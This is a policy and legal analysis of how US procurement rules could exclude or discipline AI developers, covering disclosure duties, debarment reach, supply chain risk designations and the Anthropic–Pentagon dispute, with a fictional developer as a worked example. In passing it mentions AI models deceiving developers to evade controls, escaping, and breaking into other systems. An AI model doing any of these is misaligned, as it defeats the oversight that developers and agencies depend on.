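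The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only incident that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

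Larkfield would not have to report its scoring bug under this definition. The escape of OpenAI's models in July reportedly fell outside the reporting rules too, and a proposal in California would now widen those rules. The state may share reports with the federal government but does not have to, so a federal contracting officer might never see one.

### Designing a disclosure duty for AI

A federal duty could combine the 2008 rule's link to government contracts with SB 53's coverage of honest failures.

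| Element | 2008 rule | SB 53 | Possible AI duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of listed crimes or false claims | A critical safety incident | Credible evidence of a missed safeguard, a wrong safety report or a serious loss of control |
| Who must know | For debarment, a principal | The developer | A principal, the head of safety or whoever approves releases |
| Deadline | "Timely" | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 7 days for a first notice, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
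| Recipient | Inspector general and contracting officer | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | Contracting officer and federal AI evaluators, plus the inspector general if fraud is suspected |
| Confidentiality | Protection for marked information, within the law | Exempt from the state public records law | Details confidential, yearly totals published |
| Credit for disclosure | A mitigating factor in debarment | None specified | A strong reason not to exclude over the reported facts |

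An agency could write this reporting duty into its own contracts without a change to the FAR, and an official could then cite a willful failure to report as a serious contract violation. Making failure to report a safety lapse a separate cause for exclusion would require amending the FAR. The Defense Department would have to negotiate the duty into its "other transaction" agreements.

The trigger needs the most careful drafting. It should cover Larkfield's bug, because the agency relied on a wrong safety report. It should also cover a model that breaks into another company's systems, even if nobody is hurt. The 2008 clause applies only to wrongdoing connected with a particular contract, which would exclude most accidents with experimental models. An AI clause could cover them when the experimental model shares safeguards or a release process with a model that an agency uses.

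If only executives' knowledge counts, a developer can protect itself by keeping them uninformed. The clause should require staff to report serious test failures to a named person and apply the hotline requirement to commercial AI. SB 53 already requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risks, so the extra cost should be modest.

A seven-day deadline would match the notice period in GSA's AI clause. That is too short for a full investigation, so the first notice should cover only what happened, which models it affects and what the developer has done so far. The inspector general's *Contractor Disclosure Program* chart (2026) shows that the Defense Department already lets firms investigate after they disclose. Miller also preferred early notice, and his office let firms finish their internal reviews before it stepped in.

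Inspectors general are trained to investigate fraud, and few could judge whether a scoring bug made a model dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, so it would be better suited to receive technical reports. For OneGov purchases, the developer could notify GSA once, and GSA could warn every agency that uses the model.

Credit for disclosure should depend on when the developer came forward. The old voluntary program rejected firms that reported only because they knew the government was about to find out, and an AI rule could do the same. Credit should not amount to immunity. If a developer reports the same missing safeguard after every release, the official has evidence that the developer cannot control its releases.

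### Would firms report too much, or incriminate themselves?

The numbers from GSA and the Defense Department suggest that contractors did not overwhelm inspectors general with trivial reports, although commenters in 2008 predicted that cautious lawyers would cause this. A reporting duty for AI developers would produce more reports, because models misbehave far more often than contractors commit fraud. The incidents that California alleges at OpenAI alone outnumber all the disclosures GSA received in the rule's first three and a half years, but a small team of specialists could review that many reports. No team could keep up if developers also had to report every harmful answer or successful attempt to trick a chatbot.

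The self-incrimination objection is weak for companies, because the Fifth Amendment right not to testify against oneself does not protect corporations. Under the 2008 rule, individuals keep that right and firms keep their attorney-client privilege. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so Larkfield could withhold its lawyer's memo about the bug but would still have to disclose that the bug existed.

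Lawsuits are a more realistic worry. A candid report could help a state attorney general or an injured customer show that a developer's public assurances were false. The councils admitted in 2008 that disclosure might also prompt a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. But a firm that discloses early and cooperates can qualify for lower damages.

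Aviation partly solves this problem for honest mistakes by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, with the assurance that the Federal Aviation Administration will not use those reports to punish them except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI clause could similarly bar agencies from using a report of an honest failure as the sole basis for exclusion. But only legislation could reliably keep such a report out of a private lawsuit.

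Some commenters in 2008 also feared that employees would stop raising problems internally if their company had to report everything to the government. The 2008 clause increases that risk because full cooperation includes identifying the people responsible for an offense. An AI developer's report of an honest failure could leave out employees' names, since the agency mainly needs to know what is wrong with the model.

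The strongest objection is that a firm that stays silent may escape punishment, while one that reports itself may still be punished for the original violation. Miller replied that firms could not realistically expect their misconduct to stay hidden. This reply is less convincing for AI, because a skipped safety test doesn't involve missing money that an auditor could trace. Agencies can make silence riskier by reserving the right to inspect test logs and by telling the developer's employees how to contact the inspector general.

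## How far an exclusion reaches

A debarment applies to a named company, but a frontier model can also reach an agency through the developer's parent or subsidiaries, cloud providers that sell it, or software firms that license it. *Subpart 9.4* has a different rule for each of these relationships, and some of the rules let agencies keep using a debarred developer's model. The Department of Energy's copy of the interim text keeps the same rules on affiliates, existing contracts and subcontracts.

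### When one person's conduct counts as another's

Under the FAR, an official can "impute" conduct, which means treating one party's conduct as another's. An official can impute serious misconduct by an employee, officer or shareholder to the firm if the person committed it in the course of their duties, or if the firm knew about it, approved it or went along with it. Accepting the benefits of the misconduct is evidence that the firm knew or approved.

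The official can also impute the firm's misconduct to individuals who took part in it, knew about it or had reason to know. This goes further than the disclosure rule, which covers only what a firm's principals actually knew. A chief executive who ignored repeated warnings about missing tests could become personally ineligible. If that executive then ran another company, that company would have to disclose the exclusion when bidding for larger contracts.

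Congress has been stricter about fraud. The Congressional Research Service describes a statute that keeps people convicted of a felony arising from a defense contract out of management jobs on other defense contracts. A contractor that knowingly employs them in such jobs can face criminal penalties.

One partner's misconduct can also be imputed to another in a joint venture or "similar arrangement" if it was committed for the venture or the other partner knew about it. An ordinary resale agreement probably does not qualify. A cloud provider would be at greater risk of exclusion if it had helped build a government version of a model and knew that a promised safeguard was missing.

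### Parents, subsidiaries and divisions

Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other, has the power to control it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Signs of control include common managers, owners, employees or facilities. Another sign is a new company formed after an exclusion with much the same management as the excluded firm. A cloud provider that owns a minority stake in a developer is an affiliate only if the stake gives it the power to control the developer.

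An exclusion does not automatically cover a developer's affiliates, because each needs its own notice and chance to respond. After the *Agility* ruling, the official may not have to show that an affiliate did anything wrong, so the main risk is overlooking one. The official can check the list of affiliates in the developer's response and send a notice to any that have not received one.

A debarment covers every part of a company unless the official limits it, so divisions need no separate notice. xAI described Grok for Government as a set of products, so debarring xAI would cover it. If xAI had set up Grok for Government as a separate company, the official would have to name that company for the debarment to cover it.

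An official may limit a debarment to particular divisions or commodities. This could matter for a company such as Google, which sells agencies email and cloud storage as well as AI models. Some exclusions set by statute are narrower still. Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a convicted company becomes ineligible only at the facility where the violation occurred.

A limited exclusion makes sense if the fault lies in one part of the company, but not if the executives who approved an unsafe model also approve everything else. It should cover a category of product, because developers replace their models so often that an exclusion limited to one version could be obsolete within months.

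### Contracts the developer already holds

Agencies may continue contracts and subcontracts that existed when the exclusion began, unless the agency head directs otherwise. Before terminating one, the agency should consult its contracting and technical staff and its lawyers. By contrast, when a college loses eligibility for obstructing military recruiters, the Defense Department must terminate existing contracts with the college, except for small or commercial purchases.

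Although the old contract survives, the agency generally can't expand it. Unless the agency head finds compelling reasons in writing, the agency may not:

- order more than the guaranteed minimum under an indefinite-quantity contract
- place orders under a GSA schedule contract or a similar standing agreement
- add new work, exercise an option or extend the contract.

If the government debarred a developer with a OneGov deal, agencies that had already ordered the model could keep using it until their orders ended, but other agencies could no longer order it.

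Model updates are harder to classify. The FAR does not specify whether a new model delivered under an old subscription is "new work". The model probably isn't new work if the subscription already includes updates, so an agency could receive a new model from a developer that the government has just judged untrustworthy. The agency should decide as soon as the exclusion begins whether to accept updates.

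An exclusion applies throughout the executive branch, but Congress and the federal courts can still buy from the firm. It is unclear whether an exclusion stops new "other transaction" agreements. They fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose examples of nonprocurement transactions include grants and loans but not these agreements.

### Subcontracts and the off-the-shelf exception

A contractor may not sign a subcontract above $45,000 with an excluded firm unless it has a compelling reason or is buying a commercially available off-the-shelf item. The contractor first judges whether its reason is compelling, then must notify the contracting officer in writing before signing. The notice must name the subcontractor and give the contractor's reason, what it knows about the exclusion, and how it will protect the government. If the subcontract needs the government's consent, the agency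 head must also approve it in writing.

The clause *52.209-6 Protecting the Government's Interest When Subcontracting With Contractors Debarred* (2025) binds contractors to this rule. Under *9.409 Contract clause*, it goes into contracts worth more than $45,000.

The clause has a small gap because its ban covers only firms that are debarred, suspended or proposed for debarment, while *Subpart 9.4* also forbids subcontracts with firms under a voluntary exclusion. An official who accepts a voluntary exclusion should have the developer promise in the settlement not to take such subcontracts.

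The off-the-shelf exception covers an "item of supply" that sells in substantial quantities on the commercial market and reaches the government without modification. A standard software package that an agency installs on its own computers would probably qualify. A model that a developer has modified for classified work would not. Most customers use frontier models over the internet on someone else's computers. The clause does not address this arrangement, which looks more like a service than a supply.

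Congress extended the subcontract ban below the first tier in the defense authorization act for 2010. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Uniform Suspension and Debarment Requirement* (2010) put the change into effect, with exceptions for commercial purchases. If an agency buys a commercial product or service, the contractor does not have to include the ban clause in its subcontracts, so the ban stops at the first tier. In other contracts, the ban passes down through each subcontract above $45,000, except those for off-the-shelf items.

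### How contract and grant exclusions recognize each other

Executive Order 12549, which President Reagan signed in 1986, led to a separate exclusion system for grants, loans and other assistance. Its rules are now in Part 180 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Executive Order 12689, from 1989, and a later statute required agencies to treat an exclusion under either the contract or the grant system as an exclusion under both. This applies to every exclusion that an agency has initiated since August 25, 1995.

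Besides losing new federal grants, a debarred developer loses some business with organizations that receive them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Are any procurement contracts included as covered transactions?* extends the grant rules to purchases a grantee makes under the grant, if they are worth at least $25,000 or need a federal official's consent.

The provision has no exception for off-the-shelf products. A university might therefore be unable to spend $30,000 of grant money on a model that a defense contractor could buy for the same price.

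### A worked example

Suppose the official who debarred Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in the earlier examples, named no other company in the notice of March 15, 2027. Larkfield's parent company sells mapping software. Its subsidiary, Larkfield Federal, is a separate company that sells Larkfield's model to agencies. A cloud provider resells the model, an integrator is building an agency's claims-processing system on it, and a university pays for access.

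| Dealing after March 15 | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield AI bids for a new contract | Barred | FAR 9.405(a) |
| Larkfield AI finishes an existing contract | Allowed, without new work or options | FAR 9.405-1(a) |
| The parent sells mapping software to an agency | Allowed unless the official names the parent | FAR 9.406-1(c) |
| Larkfield Federal bids to supply the model | Uncertain | FAR 9.406-1(c) and 9.405-2(b) |
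| The cloud provider resells the model under an older supply agreement | Allowed | FAR 9.405-1(a)(1) |
| The cloud provider signs a new supply agreement above $45,000 | Uncertain | FAR 52.209-6 |
| The integrator signs a $200,000 subcontract with Larkfield AI for a customized model | Barred without a compelling reason | FAR 9.405-2(b) and 52.209-6 |
| The university spends $30,000 of grant money on a new subscription from Larkfield AI | Barred | FAR 9.401 and 2 CFR 180.220(b)(1) |
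| The university buys the subscription with its own money | Allowed | Outside 2 CFR 180.220(b)(1) |

Larkfield Federal can bid because the official did not name it, but it has no model of its own. To supply one, it would need a new agreement with Larkfield AI, and that agreement could violate the subcontract ban. Larkfield AI's staff also could not negotiate with the agency for Larkfield Federal, because an excluded firm may not represent another contractor. A contracting officer might also reject Larkfield Federal because of Larkfield AI's record. The official could avoid these complications by sending the subsidiary its own notice.

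The cloud provider is not excluded, so agencies can keep placing orders with it. If it needs a new supply agreement with Larkfield, it could argue that the agreement serves thousands of private customers and is not a subcontract under any government contract. If that argument fails, it could claim the off-the-shelf exception, but the agency could reply that hosted access is a service. The provider would be wise to notify the contracting officer before signing.

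The integrator could try to avoid the ban by getting the model from the cloud provider. Because the integrator's contract is for a custom system, it would have to pass the clause on to the provider if the purchase exceeded $45,000 and was not off-the-shelf. That would stop the provider from signing a new subcontract with Larkfield, but the provider could keep using its older agreement with Larkfield. If the agency had bought the system as a commercial product, the integrator would not have to pass on the clause. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, the integrator could download them without signing a subcontract.

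The university could also turn to the cloud provider, but whether the ban applied would depend on which agency gave the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lets agencies extend the ban to subcontracts of at least $25,000 below the grantee's own purchase. The Commerce Department extends it by one tier (*What contracts and subcontracts, in addition to those listed in 2 CFR*), which could cover the provider's agreement with Larkfield. The Education Department's part of the Code extends it to all lower tiers.

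At the other extreme, the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, applies exclusions only to the first tier of contracts under *What contracts and subcontracts are covered transactions?* in the Code of Federal Regulations. If a university's grant had the same limit, the university could buy Larkfield's model from the cloud provider.

### The model can outlast the exclusion

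None of these rules applies to the model itself. An agency could stop dealing with Larkfield in March and still be buying access to its model through the cloud provider in December. Real developers already have such routes through Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Small purchases are even easier, because the subcontract ban doesn't apply when a reseller pays the developer less than $45,000 for an agency's access.

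Buying an excluded developer's model through a reseller does little harm if the developer was excluded for padding its invoices. The agency now deals with a reseller it trusts, and the reseller has its own reasons to check the bills. But a reseller usually can't see how the model was trained or whether the developer ran the tests it promised. If the developer hid a dangerous capability, the agency faces the same danger whoever sells it the model.

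Agencies can close part of the gap by writing contracts that require resellers and integrators to disclose which models their products use and to get permission before supplying a model from an excluded developer. To add these terms to an existing contract, an agency would need the contractor's agreement. It should also find out how long replacing a model would take before demanding a replacement.

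A supply chain risk designation can exclude the product itself. The FAR Council's proposed rules would put such products, services and sources on a single "do not buy" list, according to the National Law Review. That list is for national security exclusions, so an ordinary debarment for a safety lapse would not put the developer's model on it.

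## When the government cannot do without the supplier

An official may have a sound case for excluding a developer and still hesitate, because agencies use its model every day. Critics say some contractors have become "too big to debar". If they are right, a large AI developer could break its safety promises with little risk of losing its federal business.

### The claim and the reply

*FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011), a paper on foreign bribery, uses BAE Systems as its case study. BAE, a British arms maker, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery program. The US government declined to debar the company because of the possible "collateral consequences", and awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts over the following year.

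According to Corporate Crime Reporter, a few large suppliers are virtually immune from debarment because the government depends on them and fears the job losses it would cause. *New Podcast*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, added that agencies had yet to exclude an entire company for violating the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials.

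In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make debarment mandatory for violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), but the Senate never passed it. Sheppard Mullin's *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* opposed the idea because debarment is not meant to punish. Stevenson and Wagoner proposed that the government buy from more firms so that the threat of exclusion would be believable.

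In *A House of Cards Falls* (2012), Tillipman responded that the phrase was a slogan that misread the FAR. Defenders of the system also argue that large firms escape debarment because they settle early. These firms have more to lose, more managers they can replace and more money for compliance staff, so they have usually begun to reform before an official decides whether to debar them.

Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* cites an OECD study in which only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment. This shows that governments seldom use the remedy, but not that a firm's size is the reason. Both sides of the debate over whether some firms are too big to debar would expect large firms to be debarred rarely, so the rarity doesn't support either side. Cases in which agencies did exclude a large firm are better evidence.

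### Four large firms that agencies excluded

| Firm | Period | What the exclusion covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom (MCI) | July 2003 to January 2004 | The company | Three-year agreement |
| Boeing | July 2003 to March 2005 | Three space-launch units | Interim agreement |
| IBM | March to April 2008 | The company | Interim agreement |
| BP | November 2012 to March 2014 | The parent and many affiliates | Five-year agreement |

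All four lost access to new federal contracts, so their size did not make them immune. But agencies only suspended three of them and proposed to debar MCI, without debarring any, and each exclusion ended in a settlement.

MCI was one of two main carriers on the government's long-distance telephone contract. When GSA barred it from new contracts in July 2003, existing contracts could continue, so agencies did not have to replace its network. GSA could therefore keep the bar in place for five months while MCI worked on its internal controls.

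Boeing's case shows more clearly how dependence on a supplier limits an exclusion. The Air Force found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing for rocket launches. It suspended only the three Boeing units responsible and moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed. But it granted waivers that let the suspended units take on some launches. The Air Force wanted two families of rockets in service in case one failed, so it could not shut Boeing out indefinitely. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses, so a later official could not have moved launches from Boeing to Lockheed.

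The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended IBM for about a week over allegations that IBM staff had obtained protected information about a competition for an EPA contract. IBM could hardly have reformed in a week, and investigations continued after the suspension ended. The case supports the claim that large firms settle sooner, but a fast settlement can come before anyone knows what the firm needs to fix.

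BP stayed excluded for almost 16 months. It kept its existing contracts but could not win new ones or acquire new federal oil leases. In February 2013 the EPA also disqualified BP's Houston facility under the Clean Water Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that only the president can waive that kind of exclusion, and only after finding that the paramount interest of the United States requires it. BP sued in August 2013, with support from the British government. It settled the following March and was bidding for leases in the Gulf of Mexico within a week.

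Agencies can exclude a large supplier for months if its existing contracts keep running or a competitor can take over the work, so "too big to debar" is an exaggeration. Exclusion is harder when an agency needs new work that only that supplier can do.

### Legal ways to keep buying

An agency head who needs an excluded firm can still buy from it by stating a compelling reason in writing. The override covers only that agency's purchases. The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR has long listed four examples of a compelling reason: only the excluded firm can supply the item, the need is urgent, national defense requires the purchase, or an agency has already agreed with the firm to settle the same events without excluding it.

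The suspending and debarring official decides whether the government can trust the developer. The override lets an agency head decide separately whether the agency needs the developer regardless. Agencies' dependence on a developer is therefore not a reason for the official to find it responsible.

Agencies can also defeat an exclusion by granting overrides freely. The Defense Department's 2026 rules for removing Claude are a better example, although they come from a supply chain risk designation, not a debarment. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exemptions were for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant one, according to CBS News, and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan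 to reduce the risk. An override for an AI developer should have the same limits, and should also name the model, the permitted use and an end date.

The government has other options with fewer drawbacks. It can let existing contracts continue, limit the exclusion to one division or type of product, or accept an administrative agreement. Limiting the exclusion worked for Boeing because its launch units were separate from its aircraft business. This would be harder with a developer that builds all its products on one model.

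### How many developers could take over

The Defense Department signed agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, so three remained when it dropped Anthropic. By contrast, the Air Force had only Lockheed to turn to when it suspended Boeing's launch units. AI models are also easier to replace than rockets. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had argued for the ban, so he had reason to praise the replacements. But military users who spoke anonymously to Reuters in March had preferred Claude.

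A developer can be replaceable for most work and still lead in one area. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began deploying it. The department was removing Claude from its systems at the same time.

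The number of alternatives also depends on the lapse. If one developer hides a failed test, agencies can move to the others. If all four test their models carelessly, there may be no responsible supplier left. In that case, putting the same safety terms in every contract would protect agencies better than exclusion.

### What it took to remove Claude

President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026, and gave those that relied on it most six months to do so. Some civilian agencies needed only days. The Office of Personnel Management could easily block Claude at once because it was still testing the tool. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that about 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code, and that a spokesman said their move to other tools had "proceeded easily".

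The State Department had designed its chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, and it soon replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the change left the chatbot with data only up to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). NASA had two chatbots based on Claude, and it was less clear that either had another model ready.

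The Defense Department had more to undo, because Claude was the first frontier model on its classified networks and for a time the only one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to remove each integration separately and that any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran.

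Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how losing Claude disrupted users' work. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which many had used to write software, along with agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because Claude Code had produced many of its prompts and workflows. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

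Some staff also delayed on purpose. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a competitor or keep a quick way back to Claude. Officials who exclude a developer should expect the same behavior if people think the decision will not last.

The deadline slipped by about a month, from August 27 to September 2 and then, through a second memo, to September 29 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". By October 5 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

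So the government's most dependent user replaced a frontier model in a little over seven months, faster than Saunders had expected. It had advantages that another agency might lack. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit* reports that the department was already bringing in other developers' models, and its leaders were determined to finish the switch. A debarment would have been less disruptive, because agencies could have kept using Claude under existing orders while they tested replacements.

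Michael drew the same lesson as Stevenson and Wagoner, calling the department's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies that want to be able to exclude a supplier should approve a second model for each important system and practice switching to it. Maintaining a backup costs money, but StateChat shows its value.

### Measures short of exclusion

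If nobody faces immediate danger and most of the evidence consists of public allegations, the official should start with a show-cause letter. In it, the official should request the test records, the name of the person who approved the release, and a list of the government systems that use the model.

Agencies may not be able to list everywhere they use a developer's models. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which almost certainly undercounts the agencies using Claude. The cybersecurity center at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used Claude through an Andesite AI product that ran on Amazon's cloud.

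When the fault lies in one model, agencies can refuse that model and keep using an older one. This can work on defense systems because, according to the court's order in the Anthropic case, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own and Anthropic cannot alter it from outside. GSA's new AI clause similarly lets civilian agencies suspend a model's use. Refusing a single model is appropriate when the developer admits the problem and is fixing it.

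A limited suspension or proposed debarment fits a developer that disputes a well-documented lapse or refuses to hand over records, if the danger is confined to one kind of product. The official could, for instance, exclude the developer's autonomous coding agents but not its document search tools. The FAR's usual tests for either action still apply.

A monitored agreement is the best choice when the official has established what happened, the developer has begun to reform and agencies would struggle to replace it. The official should not offer one merely to avoid disruption. If the executives who concealed the lapse are still in charge, an agreement would depend on their honesty, and exclusion with a few narrow overrides would protect the government better.

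### What a safety agreement would contain

BP's agreement is the nearest precedent, because it covered process safety as well as ethics. A version for an AI developer could include these terms:

| Subject | What the developer promises | How the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To follow a dated version and give 30 days' notice before loosening it | Compares each new version with the old one |
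| Releases | To give agencies no new model until a named safety executive certifies that the promised tests are complete | Reads the certificate and samples the test logs |
| Monitor | To pay an outside expert whom the agency approves | Receives the monitor's reports directly |
| Incidents | To report serious failures within seven days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Asks the monitor to look for unreported ones |
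| Employees | To let staff speak to the monitor without retaliation | Interviews staff privately |
| Continuity | To keep the current model available for nine months and help agencies move to another | Runs a trial switch |
| Breach | To accept that a serious breach is a cause for debarment | Uses the monitor's findings as evidence |

The notice period closes a gap in SB 53, because the agency would hear of a weaker rule before any model benefited from it.

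During the agreement's usual three years, a developer may release many models that cross a danger threshold or very few, so the agreement should also require a minimum number of major releases to pass the monitor's review. The monitor needs people who can read test logs and rerun a sample of the tests, because a law firm that reviews policies and training records would miss a scoring bug like Larkfield's.

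The other terms depend on the continuity term, because a developer has little reason to fear breaching them if agencies cannot leave. Nine months is slightly longer than the Defense Department needed to replace Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but an agency should not count on such help from a firm it is about to exclude. It should get a written promise of help while the developer still wants to settle.

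## Supply chain risk designations as a faster route to exclusion

The Defense Department cut off Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, without debarring it or proposing to. Such a designation requires no hearing on disputed facts, no finding about present responsibility and no end date. An official worried about a dangerous AI product might want the same shortcut. The department, however, used it after Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions on how the military could use its model, and did not accuse the company of breaking a safety promise.

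A supply chain risk designation and a notice of proposed debarment both take effect immediately, but a designation saves time afterward because the official doesn't have to prove one of the FAR's listed causes for debarment or weigh the firm's reforms. A designation can also keep a product out of government systems when another company sells it, which debarment often fails to do.

### The three powers

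The oldest power is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, but only to address the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert them.

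Before acting, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the Secretary to hear from the supplier first. The court presumed that Congress left out that requirement because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights.

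The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created the other two powers. One is section 4713 of Title 41, which lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend the exclusion. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency head can delay the notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Under this section, the agency can, for example, find that a firm is not responsible because of supply chain risk.

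The 2018 act also allows exclusion orders that cover many agencies at once. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, recommends an order after giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue one for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An exclusion covers the whole government only if all three act. Contractors must check SAM.gov for these orders.

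The first published order came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software. It applied to the intelligence community, not the whole government.

| | Debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Exclusion order under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Suspending and debarring official | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency | Secretary of Homeland Security, Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence |
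| Finding required | A listed cause, and a lack of present responsibility | Exclusion is necessary to reduce a risk from an adversary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same, but the risk can come from "any person" | A supply chain risk that less intrusive measures would not adequately reduce |
| Notice to the firm | 30 days to respond before the final decision | None required beforehand | 30 days to respond before the determination | 30 days to respond before the order |
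| Urgent cases | A suspension or proposed debarment excludes the firm at once | No special rule | Notice can wait until the agency has dealt with the urgent need | No special rule |
| What it excludes | The firm, from new contracts and grants across the executive branch | The supplier, from the Defense Department's national security systems | The supplier, from one agency's technology contracts and subcontracts | Named suppliers or products, from the agencies the order covers |
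| Length | Generally no more than three years | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Until withdrawn, with a yearly review |
| Where a firm can sue | Usually a federal district court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviews actions under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to challenge its two designations in separate courts on opposite sides of the country.

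### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had a version built for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and fire without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

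At first, the department did not see the limits as a problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it recorded no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

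On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, but said he might instead declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a government would not normally force a company to keep supplying it if that company might sabotage military software.

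Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal paperwork came afterward. On March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under both section 3252 and section 4713. The reasons were in a four-page memo, dated the day before, by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He held four things against the company:

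- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called it at the time.
- It had become hostile in the press.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the last item concerned the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

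Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language and written that "we are very close here". The supporting documents arrived later, and Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to stop using Claude by any other lawful means.

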